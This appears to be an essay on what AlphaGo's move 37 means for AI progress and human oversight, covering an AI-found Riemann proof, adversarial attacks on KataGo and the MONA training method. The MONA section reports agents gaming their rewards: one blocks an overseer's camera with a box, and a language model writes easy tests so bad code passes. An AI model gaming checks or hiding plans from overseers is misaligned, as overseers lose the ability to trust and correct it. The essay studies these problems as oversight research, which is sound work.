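On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that this might be mathematics' Move 37 moment, the point at which people realised that AI had overtaken them. This third sense of the phrase is more about people's reaction than about the machine itself.

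Fan could take in the move, a single stone, within seconds, but no human has read the whole proof, as McBurnett (2026) notes in *After the heroes*. The proof consists of 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Lean's user community certified it within a day, but the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

So the dispute is mainly about value. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, hold that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and that the AI proofs give no such insight. Months earlier, Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, had adopted as a motto Bill Thurston's remark that mathematics produces clarity and understanding, "not theorems, by themselves". By that standard, most of the value is still to come. But mathematicians had wanted to know for more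 than 150 years whether the Riemann hypothesis was true, and now they know. Understanding can also follow later. McBurnett quotes Terence Tao's call for more credit for digesting proofs, until a result has "its right proof rather than its first proof". Fan, Gu and Zhou did something similar for AlphaGo's games, spending months working out what the moves were for.

The proof is also a better example of a partnership than the match in Seoul, where Lee and AlphaGo were trying to beat each other. Alpöge and Claude worked on the same problem, although by his account "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

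Within a week of the announcement, a fellow researcher told the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström that AI was incapable of genuine creativity because no AI had independently come up with a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, calls this moving the goalposts. He adds that AI could hardly pass such a test yet, whatever its abilities, because a question takes years to gain that kind of prestige and the best models had been doing independent research-level mathematics for less than a year.

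It is less fair to accuse Hassabis of moving the goalposts, because he published his higher standard eight months before the proof. But his demand for a game as worthy of study as Go has the same practical problem. People have played Go for about 3,000 years, and they would need to play a new game for at least a few years before anyone could say it was as deep. The relativity test avoids this problem because physicists already know how important the answer is.

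## Move 37 as a warning about strategies people cannot check

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who had argued for years that advanced AI could be disastrous, drew this warning from the match in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* (2016). He wrote the essay after AlphaGo's second win and posted it on Facebook during the third game. It is about AlphaGo's play in general and doesn't mention move 37, but its argument closely fits the early reactions to that move.

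The games looked even to professionals until AlphaGo turned out to be winning, but Yudkowsky suspected that they had never been even. AlphaGo's training counted a win by half a point as much as a win by twenty, so Lee's chances of winning could have been shrinking steadily while the territory looked balanced.

Yudkowsky uses the term instrumental efficiency for an agent whose choices an observer can't improve on. When such an agent seems to make a mistake, the error is much more likely to be the observer's. If a professional thinks X is the best move and AlphaGo plays Y, the professional should conclude that X was worse than it seemed, or that Y was better. Yudkowsky didn't think AlphaGo played perfectly. He compared its moves to share prices, which are often wrong, though someone looking at a chart can't tell whether they are too high or too low.

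He also called AlphaGo cognitively uncontainable, meaning that its best options often lay outside the ones a human observer would consider. In the strong form, the observer can't see why an option works even when shown it. Yudkowsky's example is someone in the 11th century with enough computing power to search vast numbers of designs for cooling a house, but only 11th-century knowledge to judge them. This person might see the point of evaporating water indoors, by analogy with sweat. But the diagram of an air conditioner would look stupid to them, even with more computing power, because nobody at the time knew how pressure relates to heat.

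Yudkowsky thought that Go showed the strong form on a small scale, and that people should expect more of it in areas whose rules they don't fully know. Move 37 is a good example only of the weaker form, because Fan quickly saw its point. The fight that AlphaGo started four moves later, which puzzled Takao, is closer to the air conditioner example.

AlphaGo then lost the fourth game, partly because some moves that looked like mistakes really were mistakes. Yudkowsky added a note to his essay saying the loss had at least partly invalidated it. He wrote that AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", mixing moves too clever for people to follow with a few that were simply bad. He called this stage the Kasparov Window, in which a machine is partly superhuman but a person can still understand its flaws and sometimes beat it. He thought chess programs had left this stage years earlier, and that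 within a few years it would be clear from Go programs without the bugs which of his points held.

### Brilliant or broken

Go programs became much stronger, but the bugs remained. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo by training a second program, the adversary, in games against a fixed copy of it. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so it was learning to beat KataGo rather than play like it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the network's weights.

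The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained a new adversary with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The new adversary found a different weakness. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture. The adversary otherwise plays so badly that it loses to amateurs.

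People could use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the KGS server. He even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, a head start that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. This worked against the original adversary, but not against a version that Wang and colleagues trained further. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One had an attacker and a defender take turns improving against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which handles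 the board less locally. The table gives the win rates of adversaries that use the ring trick. The first three rows are from Wang and colleagues, and the rest are from Tseng and colleagues.

| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
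| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more again | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Deeper search helps, but KataGo still lost most of its games at ten million simulations a move, which take over an hour on good home hardware. The defences did make attacks harder. One new adversary won 81% of its games against the nine-round defender at 512 simulations a move, but only 4% at 4,096. Each defence also worked well against attacks the program had already faced, but a slightly different ring, which a person would handle in the same way, fooled it again. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays opponents with its own habits may never discover the weaknesses they share.

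So KataGo is not instrumentally efficient, even relative to an amateur. A person who knows the trick can look at the ring and see that KataGo is wrong. But this doesn't make a commentator's doubts about an ordinary move much more reliable, because the attacker steers the game into positions that rarely come up otherwise. KataGo had been in public use for about three years before anyone is known to have exploited them.

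KataGo's main developer thinks strong programs are weakest in long, exact tactical sequences, where professionals still sometimes calculate better. He has not heard of anyone beating them through better judgement of long-term advantage. An observer who can point to a sequence that captures a group may therefore have a real case against the program, but one who feels that a stone is on the wrong line probably doesn't. Most of the early doubt about move 37 was of the second kind.

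In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a series against KataGo by two games to one. Pelrine and others had beaten the program years earlier, so PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* is wrong to describe him as the first human to defeat it. Shin also received a handicap. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that people can no longer compete with the best programs without one.

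Shin started each game with a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's Chinese newspaper report on the second game, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He had five hours plus overtime, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate while he was thinking. Even so, few people expected him to win the series. 观察者网's Chinese news report *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) cites Korean press reports that KataGo had an overwhelming record against professionals at this handicap.

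*신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다*, a Korean newspaper report (천, 2026), says the first game went badly for Shin after an early move he had not expected. He won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, mostly by avoiding fights and protecting his head start. 羊城晚报 explains that he was cautious because when a program starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, its opponent can be almost certain that it has an answer ready. This turns Yudkowsky's rule into practical advice. Shin won by assuming that KataGo's odd moves were sound, whereas Pelrine won because he knew a situation in which they weren't.

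### Whether people catch up

In *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks, the historian Yuval Noah Harari treats move 37 as an emblem of the AI revolution because it was both alien and unfathomable. It was alien because people had explored only part of what is possible in Go over thousands of years, and AlphaGo went into areas where they had not thought to look. It was unfathomable because even after the win, DeepMind's team could not explain how the program had decided on the move. Harari worries about banks, courts and governments relying on systems like this, since voters can't challenge decisions that nobody can explain to them.

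"Alien" is too strong, since professionals already knew the shape. "Unfathomable" is partly right. The engineers could look up the program's numbers for the move, but those numbers aren't a reason for playing it, and KataGo's developer doubts that a useful verbal explanation is possible. But human professionals often can't fully explain the intuitions behind their moves either. People can also learn why a move works on the board without knowing what happened inside the network, as Fan did.

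In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a strong Go program to rate 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, and generated 58 billion alternative game patterns for comparison. The quality of human moves rose clearly after superhuman programs appeared. Professionals also played new moves more often, and these moves were more closely associated with good play than before.

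This shows that people can use what programs find, but it is weaker evidence that they understand it. The study used a Go program to rate play, so a professional who memorised the openings that programs rate highly would score higher without knowing why they were good. Many amateurs now play such openings only because programs rate them highly. Memorising can't fully explain the professionals' scores, because games soon leave any sequence a player could have memorised, but the averages don't separate memorising from understanding.

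In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues tested more directly whether people can learn from AI. They searched the network of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess as well as Go, for patterns that distinguished the lines it chose from worse ones. They kept as concepts only the patterns that were rare in human games and that they could teach to a weaker network. Four grandmasters then tried to solve chess positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's answers and tried new positions of the same kind. All four did better on the new positions.

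Four players is a very small sample, and some of the improvement could come from getting used to the style of the puzzles. The researchers had also selected the concepts for being teachable, so we can't tell from the study how much of AlphaZero's knowledge can't be taught. But the study is evidence against the idea that anything outside human practice must also be beyond human understanding. Pelrine's wins are further evidence, because a program discovered the ring trick, which nobody was known to have used before, and he learned it from game records well enough to win with it.

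Yudkowsky could accept all of this. People did come to understand air conditioners after several centuries. But someone who has to approve a plan needs to understand it before it takes effect.

### What a supervisor should approve

If AlphaGo had needed permission for every move from a professional who approved only moves he understood, he would probably have vetoed move 37, unless he understood it as quickly as Fan did. That one veto would have done little harm, because KataGo rates several other moves as about equally good. Vetoing every surprising move would have done much more harm, since it would gradually have replaced AlphaGo's judgement with the professional's, and AlphaGo was winning because its judgement was better.

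A supervisor who deferred to AlphaGo because of its past results would have allowed move 37, but also the blunders in game four. AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning might not have warned him, since KataGo's estimate stays very high until just before it loses its ring of stones. He could check moves with a second program, but Wang and colleagues report that people have used the same trick to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. Programs with similar training can share a blind spot, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

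One response is to change what the system learns to do. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose this in *MONA* (January 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step for rewards that come later, so a system can learn a step whose purpose nobody sees until the plan has succeeded. MONA instead rewards each step only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer predicts it will be. The system then has no incentive to take a step for a later payoff unless the overseer already thinks the step is a good idea.

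In one experiment, a simulated agent earned reward for pushing boxes into a hole. The designers wanted it to push in only one box, and a camera was supposed to end the task once it did. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera's view with a box and then push in more. With MONA, it pushed in one box and stopped, because blocking the camera earned nothing by itself and the overseer did not approve of it. In another experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary training, it learned to write easy tests that bad code could pass. MONA largely prevented this.

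The drawback of MONA is that the system can learn only long-term strategies whose value the overseer can recognise beforehand. If the professionals of 2016 had overseen AlphaGo's training this way, it would probably not have learned to play move 37. They could have studied such moves, changed their minds and approved them in later training. But if overseers simply approve whatever has won before, they are again rewarding results, and the system again has an incentive to find plans they don't understand. MONA is therefore most attractive where a hidden bad plan would do a lot of damage and a merely competent plan is good enough, neither of which was true of AlphaGo.

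Go makes supervising an AI look easier than it usually is, because the game has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a loss does no harm. After AlphaGo lost game four, Hassabis told reporters that the defeat was a valuable learning tool that would help his team find the program's weaknesses (Fortune, 2016). Few people would say the same about a power grid failure or a medical treatment that killed patients.

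*Move 37 in the Boardroom* (Liberty, 2026), a 30 November essay in an investment newsletter, applies the problem to companies. It describes a hypothetical AI lab that uses its best unreleased models to plan how to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and electricity. If a model predicted the next shortage a year before anyone else, the right purchase would look like a crazy overpayment until competitors noticed it too. Investors normally judge such decisions by working out how the executives think, which would not help much if the plan came from a model.

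The essay points out that a game of Go ends in a few hours, whereas a giant acquisition may take years to show results. Even then, nobody can see what would have happened without the acquisition, and a bad decision may have succeeded by luck or a good one may have failed.

Executives may also have their own reasons for accepting a plan they can't understand. Liberty compares AI to the consultants companies hire to justify what they already want to do, and expects it could easily write a memo explaining why a terrible acquisition is visionary. A model's long record of good decisions would offer some protection, but new models replace old ones every few months. By the time a ten-year investment had paid off or failed, the company would be taking advice from a different model.
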